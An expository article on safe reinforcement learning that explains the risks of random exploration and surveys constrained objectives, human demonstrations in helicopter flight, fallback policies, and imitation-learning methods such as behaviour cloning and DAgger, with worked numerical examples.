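# Human demonstrations and enforced rules as ways to keep reinforcement learning safe

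## Why trial-and-error learning is dangerous, and two ways people can limit it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trying actions and observing the results, without being given correct answers. After each action it receives a numerical reward, and over many attempts it comes to favour actions that earn more. Engineers have used the method for games, robots, data centre cooling and fine-tuning large language models. Restarting a simulated game erases a bad move, but a real machine can wreck itself or injure someone while learning, and later success can't undo the damage. People can reduce this danger by recording a competent person doing the task, so that learning starts from reasonable behaviour, or by writing rules that a separate program enforces on whatever the learning program tries.

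### How a reinforcement learner works

For example, a program, called the learner, might steer a wheeled robot that carries parcels along a loading dock. At each step the learner reads the state, which here is the robot's square on a grid, and picks an action, which is a move north, south, east or west. The robot arrives on a new square and the learner receives a reward, say +10 for a delivered parcel and −1 for every move, to discourage unnecessary moves. The learner's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state, and training changes that rule.

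The standard mathematical description of such a problem is the Markov decision process. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write it as ⟨S, A, T, R⟩, where S is the set of states, A is the set of actions, T is a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, and R is a reward function. "Markov" refers to the assumption that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, not on how the robot got there. The learner usually starts without knowing T or R and has to learn about both by acting.

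Its aim is to maximise the expected return, a sum of future rewards in which later ones count for less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a parcel worth 10 points that arrives twenty steps from now adds only about 1.2 to the return. Discounting keeps the sum finite in tasks that never end. It also reduces the weight of distant harm. A penalty of 100 points fifty steps ahead lowers the return by about half a point, less than the penalty for a single move.

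To choose well, the learner needs a forecast for each option. The value function Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. Q-learning, a widely used algorithm, keeps a table of such forecasts for the best possible policy and corrects one entry after each step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′, and α is a step size between 0 and 1. The bracketed term is the difference between the new estimate of the action's value and the old one.

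Early estimates are mostly wrong, so a learner that always took the action with the highest estimate could settle on a poor route and never find out that it was poor. It has to explore by trying actions whose results it does not yet know. In the simplest method, ε-greedy exploration, the learner picks an action at random with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the one with the highest estimate.

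### What random exploration costs

Now suppose the south side of the dock is a sheer drop and the robot has to drive along the edge. At every step, one of the four moves destroys it. Let ε be 10%, and assume, generously, that the learner's deliberate choices are all perfect. The risk at each step is then 0.10 × 0.25, or 2.5%. The robot's chance of surviving 100 steps is 0.975¹⁰⁰, or about 8%, so its chance of going over the edge is about 92%. By step 28, it is more likely than not to have fallen. Cutting exploration to 1% lowers the risk over 100 steps to 22%, but over 1,000 steps, which is a short training run, the risk is again 92%.

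García and Fernández describe most exploration methods as "blind to the risk of actions". In the dock example, the random draw is as likely to pick the fatal move as any of the other three.

A large penalty for going over the edge, whether −100 or −1,000,000, does not help the agent avoid its first fall, because the update rule uses the number r only after the action. Until the first fall, the entry for "south" looks like the entry for any other untried move. With α = 0.5 and a table full of zeros, a penalty of 100 moves that entry to −50 after the first fall and to −75 after the second. The table also has a separate entry for each square, so if the edge is thirty squares long, the agent must learn the danger of each one separately. A neural network generalises between similar states and needs fewer falls, but it still needs some. García and Fernández make the same criticism of a method that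 estimates the probability of ending in an error state, because the estimate becomes accurate only if the helicopter crashes, or the company goes bankrupt, repeatedly.

Nor does a penalty reach the random moves. A classic teaching exercise puts a learner on a grid beside a cliff, with −1 for each move, −100 for a fall and 10% random actions. Q-learning finds the shortest route, right along the edge, and goes on falling, because the random moves ignore the table. A related algorithm, Sarsa, includes the effect of its own random moves in its estimates and learns a longer path away from the cliff. That is an improvement, but Sarsa too locates the cliff by falling off it. (An experiment with penalties in the video game Pong, taken up later with the other Atari games, tests the remedy on a harder task.)

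The exercise tolerates all this because each fall returns the learner to the start. Much of the theory makes a similar assumption. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) point out that trial-and-error algorithms work only if catastrophe is impossible, either because no action has irreversible effects or because someone resets the learner at the start of each episode. The usual measure of success is an average. A learner that makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 steps and 1,000 mistakes in a million has cut its error rate from 1% to 0.1%, so it counts as doing well even though it keeps making mistakes. Plaut and colleagues instead multiply together the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step, as in the dock calculation, and require the total risk to stay close to that of a competent supervisor. A companion paper, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible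 Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), gives the example that "a self-driving car cannot compensate for a crash by driving superbly later".

### Average costs and rules that may never be broken

One response is to keep a separate account for harm, so that nobody has to price a wrecked robot in parcels. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, set out the usual form, the constrained Markov decision process. It adds a cost function c(s, a), which is high for harmful steps and zero for harmless ones, and a limit ξ:

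maximise the expected return, subject to: expected total cost ≤ ξ

In practice, many algorithms solve this by maximising the reward minus λ times the cost, raising λ while the cost is over the limit. This is still a penalty, but the algorithm adjusts its weight during training. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) reports the familiar result that small penalties leave policies unsafe, while large ones make them so cautious that they fail at the task.

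A limit on expected cost applies only to the average across runs, so a limit of 0.01 falls per run permits the loss of one robot in every hundred runs on average. Such a limit is sensible for battery use or tyre wear, but not for collisions with people. Wagner and colleagues object that much research nonetheless uses positive limits, such as a total cost of 25 in Safety Gymnasium, a common set of simulated robot tasks. A stricter formulation limits the probability that a run contains any unsafe state, and a still stricter one requires the cost to stay within its bound at every step with probability 1. If staff put the dock robot back after each fall, its expected number of falls in 100 steps is 2.5, its probability of at least one fall is 92%, and it breaks the every-step rule from the first step, which already carries some risk.

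Mathematically, setting the average limit to zero closes the gap, because costs cannot be negative and an average of zero therefore means that violations have probability zero. But reaching zero is difficult. Wagner and colleagues construct a small example in which Constrained Policy Optimization, a well-known algorithm from 2017, gets stuck. The learner must pass through a state that offers one harmful action and one good one. While the learner still sometimes takes the harmful action, the algorithm blocks any increase in visits to that state, so the learner never makes full use of the good action. In the dock example, the robot would avoid the edge altogether when it only needed to stop turning south. Wagner and colleagues' own method requires only a fraction of the largest available cost reduction at each update, which leaves room to fix the harmful action itself.

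In the strict sense, a constraint is a condition on states or actions that must hold regardless of the reward. A cap on average cost is weaker, though researchers also call it a constraint.

### Safety during training and safety in use

A policy can be safe after training and still have caused many accidents during it. Wachi and colleagues tabulate several dozen algorithms and mark whether theory guarantees safety during training, after convergence, or both. They list no guarantee at either stage for some of the best-known algorithms that cap average cost, including Constrained Policy Optimization. Others have a guarantee only after convergence. Most of the algorithms designed to meet a safety limit at every step have both guarantees.

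Wagner and colleagues explicitly assume that training takes place in simulation or some other controlled setting, where violations do no harm, and they do not address safe exploration. This assumption is reasonable wherever a good simulator exists, but it doesn't help a learner that must train on the real machine, or whose simulator gets the edge of the dock slightly wrong.

Conversely, a learner can be kept safe during training and still be unsafe afterward. If a supervisor pulls it back from every edge but those corrections don't enter the training data, it may finish training with no reason to avoid edges, and may fall once the supervisor is gone.

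Guarantees of safety during training rest on strong assumptions. Plaut and colleagues discuss two algorithms that provably stay within initially unknown safety limits, and note that both assume periodic resets, observable safety costs and a strictly safe policy available from the start.

### Knowledge from outside

García and Fernández argue that in high-risk settings, a learner cannot avoid every disaster if it learns only from its own interaction with the environment, because it has to visit a bad state before it can label that state as bad.

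Demonstrations are one source of that knowledge. A demonstration is a recording of the states a teacher met and the actions the teacher took, where the teacher may be a person or an existing controller. The most direct way to use demonstrations is behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to predict the teacher's action in each recorded state. Rules are the other source. People write a constraint precisely enough for a program to check, called a specification, and an enforcer outside the learner blocks or replaces any action that would break it. A shield is an enforcer that engineers compute in advance from a specification and a model of the environment. Each source lacks information the other can provide. A recording of a good driver on the dock contains no falls, so a learner can't tell from it that the drop is dangerous. The rule "never move south from an edge square" identifies the dangerous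 move exactly but doesn't help the learner deliver parcels.

The survey by García and Fernández divides safe reinforcement learning into methods that change the objective, where they put the constrained Markov decision process, and methods that change exploration. Under exploration they list three uses of outside knowledge:

- Initial knowledge: examples from a teacher set the learner's starting estimates or starting policy, and ordinary exploration follows.
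- A policy derived from demonstrations: the recordings serve to build a model of the environment, and an algorithm works out a policy from that model offline.
- Teacher advice: a teacher supplies actions or information while the learner is exploring.

Demonstrations supply the first two. Enforced rules have no separate heading in the 2015 scheme. The closest fit is teacher advice, since the teacher in the survey can be a simple controller. One method listed there, by Geramifard and colleagues, already works much like an enforcer. A function checks each proposed action, and if the check fails, the agent takes a teacher's action instead, which is assumed to be safe. García and Fernández name two weaknesses: someone must describe the forbidden states correctly, and the check needs at least a partial model of the system. A recent textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), now treats the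 approach separately, in a part of its safety chapter on shields, action masks and recovery policies.

The survey traces advice back to John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence. In *Programs with Common Sense*, McCarthy (1959) proposed an "advice taker", a program whose users could improve its behaviour "merely by making statements to it" in a formal language. He had already considered letting a machine try out arbitrary behaviours, but rejected the idea because so few of them would be interesting. He objected to the waste and did not mention danger, but his remedy was also to tell the program something before it starts searching. The statements described the situation and what the user wanted, so they were closer to written rules than to recorded examples.

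García and Fernández warn that good initial knowledge reduces the trouble with random exploration but does not by itself prevent disasters in the exploration that follows, because the learner will reach states that the teacher never showed it. In the dock example, the danger remains even without new states. The 92% figure is for a learner whose deliberate choices are already perfect, so a flawless demonstration cannot lower it. As long as a tenth of the moves are random, the risk stays at 2.5% a step however good the teacher is, so something has to act during exploration itself.

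Advice can limit this danger if it comes at the right moment. A learner that asks for advice needs a way to detect when it needs help. In a 1997 scheme by Clouse, the learner asked whenever its estimates for all actions were close together. In mazes they nearly always are, so the learner asks even when it doesn't need help. García and Fernández tried handing control to the teacher once the current state was more than a fixed distance from any familiar one. They later concluded that help triggered this way could arrive too late, and instead let the probability of taking advice rise gradually. If the teacher decides when to step in, someone has to watch all the time. An enforcer can monitor the learner constantly, but only for harms that someone has written down.

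Plaut and colleagues prove that, in general, any algorithm that can ask a teacher for help either keeps asking constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even when the teacher could avoid one with certainty. Their own algorithm does better if the teacher's policy belongs to a class simple enough to learn under ordinary conditions, and if an action that is safe in one situation is about as safe in similar ones. It then asks for help less and less often, and its extra risk compared with the teacher shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer. However, a learner that matches a careless teacher will cause accidents about as often as the teacher does.

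## Helicopter flight: starting from a pilot's recorded actions

In the dock example, a perfect demonstration did not reduce the robot's chance of going over the edge, because all of the remaining risk came from random moves. A learner that never moved at random would avoid that risk, but it would need another way to learn how its machine behaves. In the mid-2000s, researchers at Stanford University used recordings of a human pilot to learn how radio-controlled helicopters behave.

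A helicopter is harder to control than a fixed-wing aircraft. Engineers can't work out from its dimensions alone how it will respond, so at least part of that knowledge has to come from flight data. Random control movements would soon crash the helicopter and end the training. Expert pilots can fly helicopters reliably, even upside down, so a learner can get useful data from recordings of their flights instead.

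*Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning in Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2005) contrasted this with Kearns and Singh's E³ algorithm, then a leading theoretical method for learning an unknown environment. E³ deliberately sends the learner to states it can't yet predict, until its model is accurate everywhere the learner can reach. On a helicopter, some of those states lead to a crash, and in a chemical plant the same search could cause an explosion. Human exploration is dangerous too. The project's first crash happened when a pilot pushed the control sticks to their extremes to find the aircraft's limits, and the strain broke up the rotor head in mid-air.

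### Record, model, fly and repeat

Abbeel and Ng's method, which they call apprenticeship learning, has five steps:

1. A pilot flies the task several times. A computer records the states and the pilot's control inputs, and averages the reward the pilot earned.
2. A program fits a dynamics model to all the recordings so far. The model predicts the next state from the current state and the controls.
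3. A reinforcement learning algorithm searches for the policy that earns the most reward in the model. Nothing flies during this step.
4. The real helicopter flies that policy several times, and the computer records the flights.
5. If the policy's average reward is close to the pilot's, the process stops. Otherwise the new recordings join the old ones and the process returns to step 2.

Behaviour cloning would use the recordings to learn what the pilot does. Here they show how the helicopter responds, and the algorithm works out the controls itself, so the resulting policy can fly better than the pilot. (Cloning also suffers from small errors that build up, a problem that belongs with the driving experiments.)

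Every test flight is the learner's best attempt at the task, given what it has learned, and no step includes random moves. Abbeel and Ng expected such flights to be gentler than deliberate exploration. They report that none of the many dozens of policies they had flown jerked the helicopter back and forth as their pilot had.

### Why the pilot's data can replace deliberate exploration

The 2005 theorem concerns a tolerance α and a failure probability δ, both chosen in advance. With probability at least 1 − δ, the method stops with a policy that satisfies

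value of the learned policy ≥ value of the pilot's policy − α

and the number of rounds it needs grows at most polynomially in 1/α, 1/δ, the length of a flight, the largest possible reward and the size of the problem. The pilot must supply enough flights, and each round must include enough test flights, but these numbers are polynomial too.

The theorem assumes that the reward function and the distribution of starting states are known, and that only the dynamics are unknown. The dynamics must also take one of two forms. Either there are finitely many states and actions, or the next state is a linear function of the controls and of features of the current state that engineers chose beforehand, plus random noise of known size. In the second case, the helicopter's true dynamics must be among those the model can describe. The pilot's demonstrations can be poor, as long as they pass through the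 states that a good policy would visit.

The proof starts from a result called the simulation lemma. Suppose that a model's next-state probabilities are wrong by at most ε in a certain set of situations, and that a policy stays within that set except with probability η. Then the policy's value in the model differs from its real value by at most

H²εR + ηHR

where H is the number of steps in a flight and R is the largest reward for a step. With 100 steps, rewards of at most 1, ε = 0.0001 and η = 0.01, the difference is at most 2 points out of about 100. The model may be hopelessly wrong about states that the policy hardly ever visits.

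The pilot's recordings have made the model accurate where the pilot flies, so it predicts the pilot's score correctly. The search in step 3 could have chosen the pilot's own policy, so the policy it chose must score about as well or better in the model. If that policy does clearly worse than the pilot on the real helicopter, the model's score for it was too high, and by the lemma the policy must have visited states where the model is inaccurate. The test flights have recorded those states, so the model improves using data that exploration would otherwise have had to collect. This can happen only a limited number of times before the model is accurate everywhere that matters.

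The guarantee concerns performance, and it limits crashes only by limiting the number of rounds. A failed test may be a slightly wobbly hover or a wreck, and both count as data in the proof. Some bad flights should be expected, since a search for the highest reward in a flawed model can favour a manoeuvre precisely because the model overestimates its reward. The number of demonstrations that the proof requires is polynomial but can still be huge. For a toy problem with 100 states, four actions, 100 steps, a tolerance of 10 points and δ = 5%, it is above 10¹⁸. Far fewer may be enough in practice, but with a bound this large, the evidence that the method works on real helicopters has to come from the flight tests.

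### What the helicopters flew

Abbeel, Coates and colleagues (2006), in *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight*, tried the loop on a helicopter weighing about 6 kg. The pilot recorded five minutes of data, sweeping each control back and forth at varying speeds and flying upright throughout because the sensors were less accurate upside down. The first model built from this data was good enough for flips and rolls. "Funnels", fast sideways circles with the helicopter pitched steeply, took two rounds of the loop, and no task took more than three.

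For more difficult aerobatics, Abbeel, Coates and Ng (2010), in *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning*, also used the recordings to define the task. It is difficult to write down a path for a flip that a real helicopter can follow, and no pilot flies the same flip twice. Their pilot therefore demonstrated each manoeuvre about ten times, and they typically kept the best five recordings. Simple averaging would fail, because the pilot reaches each part of the manoeuvre at a different time in each recording, and an average of several flyable paths may not be flyable. Their algorithm treats each demonstration as a noisy copy of a single intended path, stretched in some places and compressed in others. It estimates the path from the current alignment of the recordings, realigns the recordings to fit the path, and repeats. The researchers could also add advice, such as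 that a flip should stay in one place.

The aligned recordings also improved the model. A first version, fitted to 20 minutes of general flying, left out the airflow around the helicopter, and in some manoeuvres its error in vertical acceleration reached 3g. Because all the demonstrations of a manoeuvre go through the same stages, the program could fit a separate version for each moment, giving most weight to data recorded within a second or two of it. The reward penalised departures from the intended path. A control algorithm planned the whole manoeuvre in advance, then recomputed the plan for the next two seconds 20 times a second during the flight. If the result was unsatisfactory, the flight data was used to refit the model.

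| Manoeuvre | Pilot's data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Flips and rolls (2006) | 5 minutes of upright control sweeps | Flew with the first model |
| Tail-in funnel (2006) | The same sweeps, plus funnels by the pilot | Average position error of 1.5 m over 12 circuits; experts keep this up for one or two |
| Airshow of about a dozen manoeuvres (2010) | 20 minutes of general flight, plus about 10 demonstrations | Position error of 3.29 m on the first flight, 1.75 m after the model learned from autonomous flights |
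| Tic-toc, a pendulum swing with the tail down (2010) | As for the airshow | Succeeded on the first attempt, after hand-written paths had failed repeatedly |
| Landing with the engine off (2010) | 10 minutes of unpowered descents and 10 minutes of powered sweeps | 25 landings, no damage |
| Chaos, flipping while spinning at about 320° a second (2010) | Demonstrations of ordinary flips | Sustained flight |

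The airshows also included loops, stall-turns, knife-edge flight and inverted hovering. The pilot agreed that the computer flew better than he had in his demonstrations. The theorem assumes that a model can match the real dynamics, which Abbeel and colleagues conceded in 2010 was "highly unlikely to hold true" for a helicopter. The procedure still worked, and it took far fewer rounds than the theory could guarantee.

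The good record of these flights depended on people's precautions as well as on demonstrations. In an unpowered descent, large control inputs slow the rotor until the helicopter can no longer recover, so the pilot made only small, gentle sweeps with the engine off. The model learned the effects of larger inputs from powered flight, where they were less dangerous. In 2006, the team tried an algorithm that infers a reward function from a pilot's flying, but its intermediate rewards often produced policies that were unsafe to fly, so the researchers adjusted the reward weights by hand. In the 2010 system, the computer's commands reached the helicopter only while a safety pilot held down a switch on the transmitter, so the pilot could take back control by letting go.

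### Recordings as a starting point for the learner

Smart and Kaelbling (2000), in *Practical Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Spaces*, had already used human data more directly, without a dynamics model. The learner applies its ordinary update rule to the teacher's experience, so that its value function contains useful estimates before it takes control. Their algorithm "safely approximates the value function" only in the numerical sense that it prevents extreme estimates; it doesn't prevent the robot from hitting a wall. It checks whether a new situation lies within the data it has seen and whether the predicted value is plausible. If either check fails, it uses a weighted average of known values instead.

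A short recording shows what the learner gains. Suppose a teacher takes three actions, and only the last earns a reward, of 1. The table of values starts at zero, the discount factor is 0.9 and, for simplicity, the step size α is 1. Working backwards:

- The third action gets 1.
- The second gets 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9.
- The first gets 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

A program that processed the steps in the order they happened would need three passes to reach the same values. The recorded action now has the highest estimate in each of the three states, so a learner that always chose the action with the highest estimate would repeat the teacher's route.

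Every other entry is still zero. If the recording comes from the edge of the loading dock, the move over the drop and the harmless move away from it have the same value, with no evidence behind either. Some learners instead start with high estimates to encourage exploration. If every entry began at 1, the same update would lower the value of the teacher's first action to 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and the learner would immediately switch to an untried action still valued at 1.

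In their later robot experiments, Smart and Kaelbling split training into two phases (*Effective Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Robots*, 2002). First, a person with a joystick or a simple control program drove the robot while the learner observed the states, actions and rewards. Then the learner took control and continued to learn. One task was to drive along a corridor, with a reward of 10 at the far end and zero elsewhere. In simulation, a robot choosing random turns took at least two hours to reach the reward for the first time. The real robot completed its training in about two hours, and its final performance was statistically indistinguishable from the best one of the researchers could achieve with the joystick.

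The demonstrations were deliberately unpolished. The person drove "quite sloppily", and the learner improved faster from this varied driving than from the control program's more uniform runs. Just after the handover, performance dropped for a while. Smart and Kaelbling saw the same dip in many tasks and attributed it to the new situations the learner meets once it is in control. In a corridor, the dip added some extra steps, but it might destroy a helicopter. Such cases underlie García and Fernández's warning that initial knowledge doesn't make later exploration safe.

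Driessens and Džeroski (2004), in *Integrating Guidance into Relational Reinforcement Learning*, studied problems in which random exploration almost never finds a reward. In one, the learner has to put ten stacked blocks on the floor. Only one of about 59 million arrangements is the goal, and even one move away from it, 73 moves are possible. Without guidance, the learner never earned a reward. One version, which stored examples and compared new situations with them, reached a nearly optimal policy with a little guidance, and as few as five demonstrations could be enough. A second version, which built a decision tree, learned nothing useful from 100 perfect demonstrations and needed 500 to make any progress.

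Adding perfect examples could even delay learning. On an easier stacking task, the decision-tree version made no progress while it received 100 or more optimal demonstrations in a row. A run of perfect examples contains no bad actions for comparison, which is the same gap as the zeros in the three-step table. Driessens and Džeroski suggest mixing demonstrations with the learner's own attempts, so that it sees both good and bad actions, and letting it ask for a demonstration from any starting point where it has failed. This works well with blocks, but collecting bad actions is expensive when they are crashes.

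After the initial guidance, the learner used Boltzmann exploration, which chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(Q/T). A higher temperature T makes the choice more random. In the first state of the three-step recording, with four actions available and T = 0.5, the learner would repeat the teacher's action 63% of the time and take each of the others 12% of the time. If one of those others is fatal, the demonstration has roughly halved the risk, from 25% under a uniformly random choice to 12%. At T = 0.1 the risk falls to about 0.03%, but the learner hardly explores and has little chance to improve on its teacher.

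Recordings can also initialise policies directly. García and Fernández's survey describes Martín H. and de Lope's winning entry in the helicopter task of the 2009 Reinforcement Learning Competition. It used an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps a population of policies, tests them and builds new ones from the most successful. The starting population included several neural networks cloned from teacher policies that flew without errors, so the search began near good solutions. The survey puts 2011 work by Koppejan and Whiteson in the same category of methods that start from prior knowledge.

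The competition ranked entries by their reward after learning. Crashes carried large penalties, so a winner had to learn to avoid them, but the ranking didn't count crashes during learning. Evolution also creates new policies by altering old ones, and a small change to a network that hovers perfectly may produce one that doesn't hover at all, though in a simulator such a failure uses only computing time.

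### A cautious policy as a fallback

In all of these methods, the teacher's knowledge is used mostly before the learner takes control. SOOPER, the algorithm in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026), keeps its starting policy available throughout training. This policy, called a prior, is safe but conservative. The priors in the experiments came from simulators or previously collected data, but they could also come from recorded human demonstrations.

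SOOPER measures harm as a cost and gives each episode a budget d. Before the learner acts, the program adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come if the learner takes its proposed action and the cautious policy takes over afterwards. If the total is below d, the learner takes the action. Otherwise the cautious policy acts. The estimate is pessimistic because it includes a penalty wherever the learned dynamics model is uncertain. With a budget of 10, a cost so far of 6 and an estimate of 3, the learner may proceed. On an unfamiliar stretch of track, the penalty might raise the estimate to 5, and the cautious policy would act because the total of 11 exceeds the budget. This check is an enforcer in the sense used earlier.

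The learner plans inside the model, where mistakes do no harm. A simulated episode ends whenever the check would have called in the cautious policy, and the learner then receives a low estimate of the reward that policy would have earned from there. This gives the learner a reason to avoid the cautious policy only when it can do better within the budget. The learner also gets a bonus for visiting states where the model is uncertain. Abbeel and Ng had dropped this kind of deliberate exploration because it crashed helicopters, and SOOPER restores it, subject to the check. As flights or drives add data, the check's penalty for uncertainty shrinks and the learner can safely try more.

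Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the budget in every training episode. They also bound the cumulative regret, which is the total reward lost during training compared with the best safe policy. Over N episodes, the bound is proportional to √N times a factor for how much there is to learn about the dynamics. If that factor grows slowly enough, the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. The proofs require smooth dynamics with known limits on how fast they can change, Gaussian noise, a model whose uncertainty range contains the true dynamics, and a cautious starting policy that meets the budget under every version of the dynamics considered possible at the start. If the starting policy is unsafe, falling back on it does not make training safe. Because the budget applies to expected cost, it still permits occasional crashes.

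In practice, SOOPER estimates uncertainty from the disagreement among several neural networks, which doesn't strictly satisfy the assumptions of the proof. It still stayed within its budget throughout training on five simulated tasks whose dynamics differed from those the prior had trained on, and it matched or beat the reward of every competing method that stayed within budget. It also stayed within budget when balancing a pole using only camera images, and when its prior came from a fixed set of two million recorded steps in a simulated navigation task.

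The hardware test used a small remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The controller made 60 decisions a second and had to cope with delays in steering and position sensing. Its cautious policy came from a physics simulator. Over five training runs, the car met the safety constraint throughout and ended with roughly twice the reward of the policy it started from. Each episode began with the car back at a starting position. Wendl and colleagues name learning without such resets as an open problem, along with constraints on particular states instead of on total cost.

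## Driving: copying errors and a teacher who takes over

Behaviour cloning copies the teacher's recorded actions directly, without a dynamics model like the one built from the helicopter recordings. An early example is ALVINN (Pomerleau, 1988), a neural network that steered a modified Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. It learned from simulated road images and could follow a 400-metre path through the woods at walking pace, but it failed on sharp bends when its training roads curved less than the real one.

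Pomerleau, in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1991), replaced the simulated roads with a human driver. A person drove the van at about 4 miles per hour for five minutes while the network learned to match their steering from the camera image. The network was tiny, with a 30 by 32 pixel input, five hidden units and 30 output units for the steering direction. After training, it drove the van at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed, including on stretches of road that were not in its training data.

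### Recoveries that the driver never recorded

A good driver stays near the middle of the road, so the recordings don't show the network how to get back there after drifting toward the edge. Long straight stretches cause another problem, because a network that trains on hundreds of similar images loses its ability to take curves.

Pomerleau generated the missing examples of recovery in software, so the network learned to recover although the driver never left the lane. The software shifted each camera image sideways in steps of 25 cm, seven to the left and seven to the right, so that the van appeared to be up to 1.75 m out of position, and then adjusted the steering to match. In a companion paper, *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau also rotated the images by up to 6 degrees and gave the rule that the new steering direction should aim for the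 point on the road ahead that the driver was already heading for. If the altered image puts the van a metre too far right, the correct answer is a left turn towards that point.

The program kept 200 images in memory and replaced 15 in each round to preserve variety. In the 1991 version, it discarded the ten images the network already handled best. It chose the other five at random so that examples of the driver steering badly would not accumulate.

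The trick relies on geometry. A van out of position on an empty road differs from a well-placed one by a known shift and rotation, and a simple steering model gives the right response. It would be much harder to fabricate the view from a skidding car, or the right response to a lorry pulling out. The network also learned unintended habits by copying. On a poorly defined dirt road with a ditch on the right, it learned to steer mainly by the ditch. When the van drove back the other way, with the ditch on its left, it swerved from side to side.

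### Why small errors grow

Behaviour cloning chooses the policy with the lowest average error on states the teacher visited, but when the policy drives, its own actions determine which states it reaches. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) worked out how much this difference can worsen the policy's performance.

Suppose a trip has T steps and each step costs between 0 and 1. Let e be the cloned policy's average error rate on the teacher's states. Until its first mistake, the learner is in states the teacher could have reached, so e describes it accurately. After that mistake, e gives no information about it, and in the worst case it pays 1 at every remaining step, or up to T in total. The chance of making a first mistake, added up over the trip, is at most Te. Multiplying the two gives

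cost of the learner ≤ cost of the teacher + T²e

With e = 0.01 and T = 100, the extra term is 100. The total cost of a 100-step trip can't exceed 100 anyway, so the bound is uninformative. The error rate would have to fall to one in 10,000 to bring the term down to 1.

The worst case occurs only when all the errors come at the start of the trip, but evenly spread errors also do serious damage. If the learner errs with probability 1% at each step and the first mistake puts the car off the road for good, it loses an average of 37 steps out of 100. An ordinary classifier with the same error rate, whose mistakes don't affect its later inputs, would average one wrong answer in 100. On short trips, the average loss grows almost quadratically with length. Doubling the trip from 10 steps to 20 raises it from 0.53 steps to 1.97.

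### Labels for the learner's own states

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed collecting the teacher's answers in the states that the learner reaches. Their algorithm, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), works as follows:

1. The teacher drives, and a program trains a first policy on the recording.
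2. The learner drives with its current policy. At each state, the teacher gives the action they would have taken.
3. The program adds these states and answers to all the earlier data and trains a new policy on the whole collection.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, and the best policy on a validation test is the result.

A learner that drifts towards the edge thereby collects the teacher's instructions for coming back, which Pomerleau had to fabricate.

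The improved bound depends on how much one mistake can cost. Let u be the most that a single wrong action can add to the cost of the trip if the teacher drives from the next step on. Now compare a trip on which the learner drives the first 50 steps before handing over with one on which it drives only 49. The two differ in one action, so their average costs differ by at most u times the chance that this action is wrong. Adding up such comparisons for all T steps gives

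cost of the learner ≤ cost of the teacher + uTe

where e is now the error rate on the learner's own states. If a driver can undo any mistake at a cost of 5, then e = 0.01 and T = 100 give an extra cost of at most 5, down from 100. But if a mistake sends the car over a cliff, u can be as large as T and the bound goes back to T²e. The guarantee is therefore weakest for harm that can't be undone.

DAgger also doesn't guarantee a low error e. It guarantees only that, after enough rounds, one of its policies does about as well as the best single policy could have done on all the collected data. If no available policy can imitate the teacher in those states, e stays high.

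Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on the racing game Super Tux Kart, using a track that floats in space. A person supplied the correct steering with a joystick. Five times a second, the learner calculated its own steering as a weighted sum of the values in a 25-by-19-pixel image. With plain cloning, extra laps of data brought no improvement because the person's laps were all much alike. *An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) puts plain cloning's failures at three or four per lap. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell off the track after five rounds of one lap each, and never after 15.

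The same paper's Super Mario Bros. experiment gives a clear example of a missing recovery. The teacher, a planning program, always jumped well before an obstacle. The cloned policy would end up pressed against an obstacle and stay there, because no recording included that position.

### When plain copying is enough

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found that under certain conditions cloning avoids the quadratic penalty if training uses the logarithmic loss. The T² bound had long seemed to show that cloning was inherently worse than asking the teacher. The logarithmic loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to the teacher's action, summed over the recording. Minimising it selects the policy under which the recorded trips, taken whole, are most probable, so the guarantee covers whole trips too.

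Suppose that the program chooses among M candidate policies using n recorded trips. For a teacher who always acts the same way in the same state, the extra cost is at most about

T × log(M) / n

If log(M) is 10 and there are 1,000 recordings of 100 steps each, this comes to 1, ignoring constant factors. The older analysis of the same data gives 100. If the total reward for a trip has a fixed maximum, as when only arrival is rewarded, the result does not depend on the length of the trip. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, Foster and colleagues found that longer tasks did not make the cloned policy worse.

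The linear result requires the teacher's exact policy to be among the candidates, and it applies when the same policy is used at every step. Under those conditions, asking the teacher for more labels cannot improve the worst case without further assumptions. If the teacher acts partly at random, quadratic growth can return. Bagnell had already called the assumption that the right policy is among the candidates "generally far too strict". A weighted sum of a few hundred pixels is unlikely to reproduce a person's steering exactly, which may be why more laps didn't help the kart.

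Steering is also harder to copy than a button press because it is continuous, so a learner will almost never choose exactly the same angle as its teacher. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that the resulting errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task. For example, a 1 cm offset that grows by 10% at each step reaches 1.2 m after 50 steps and 138 m after 100.

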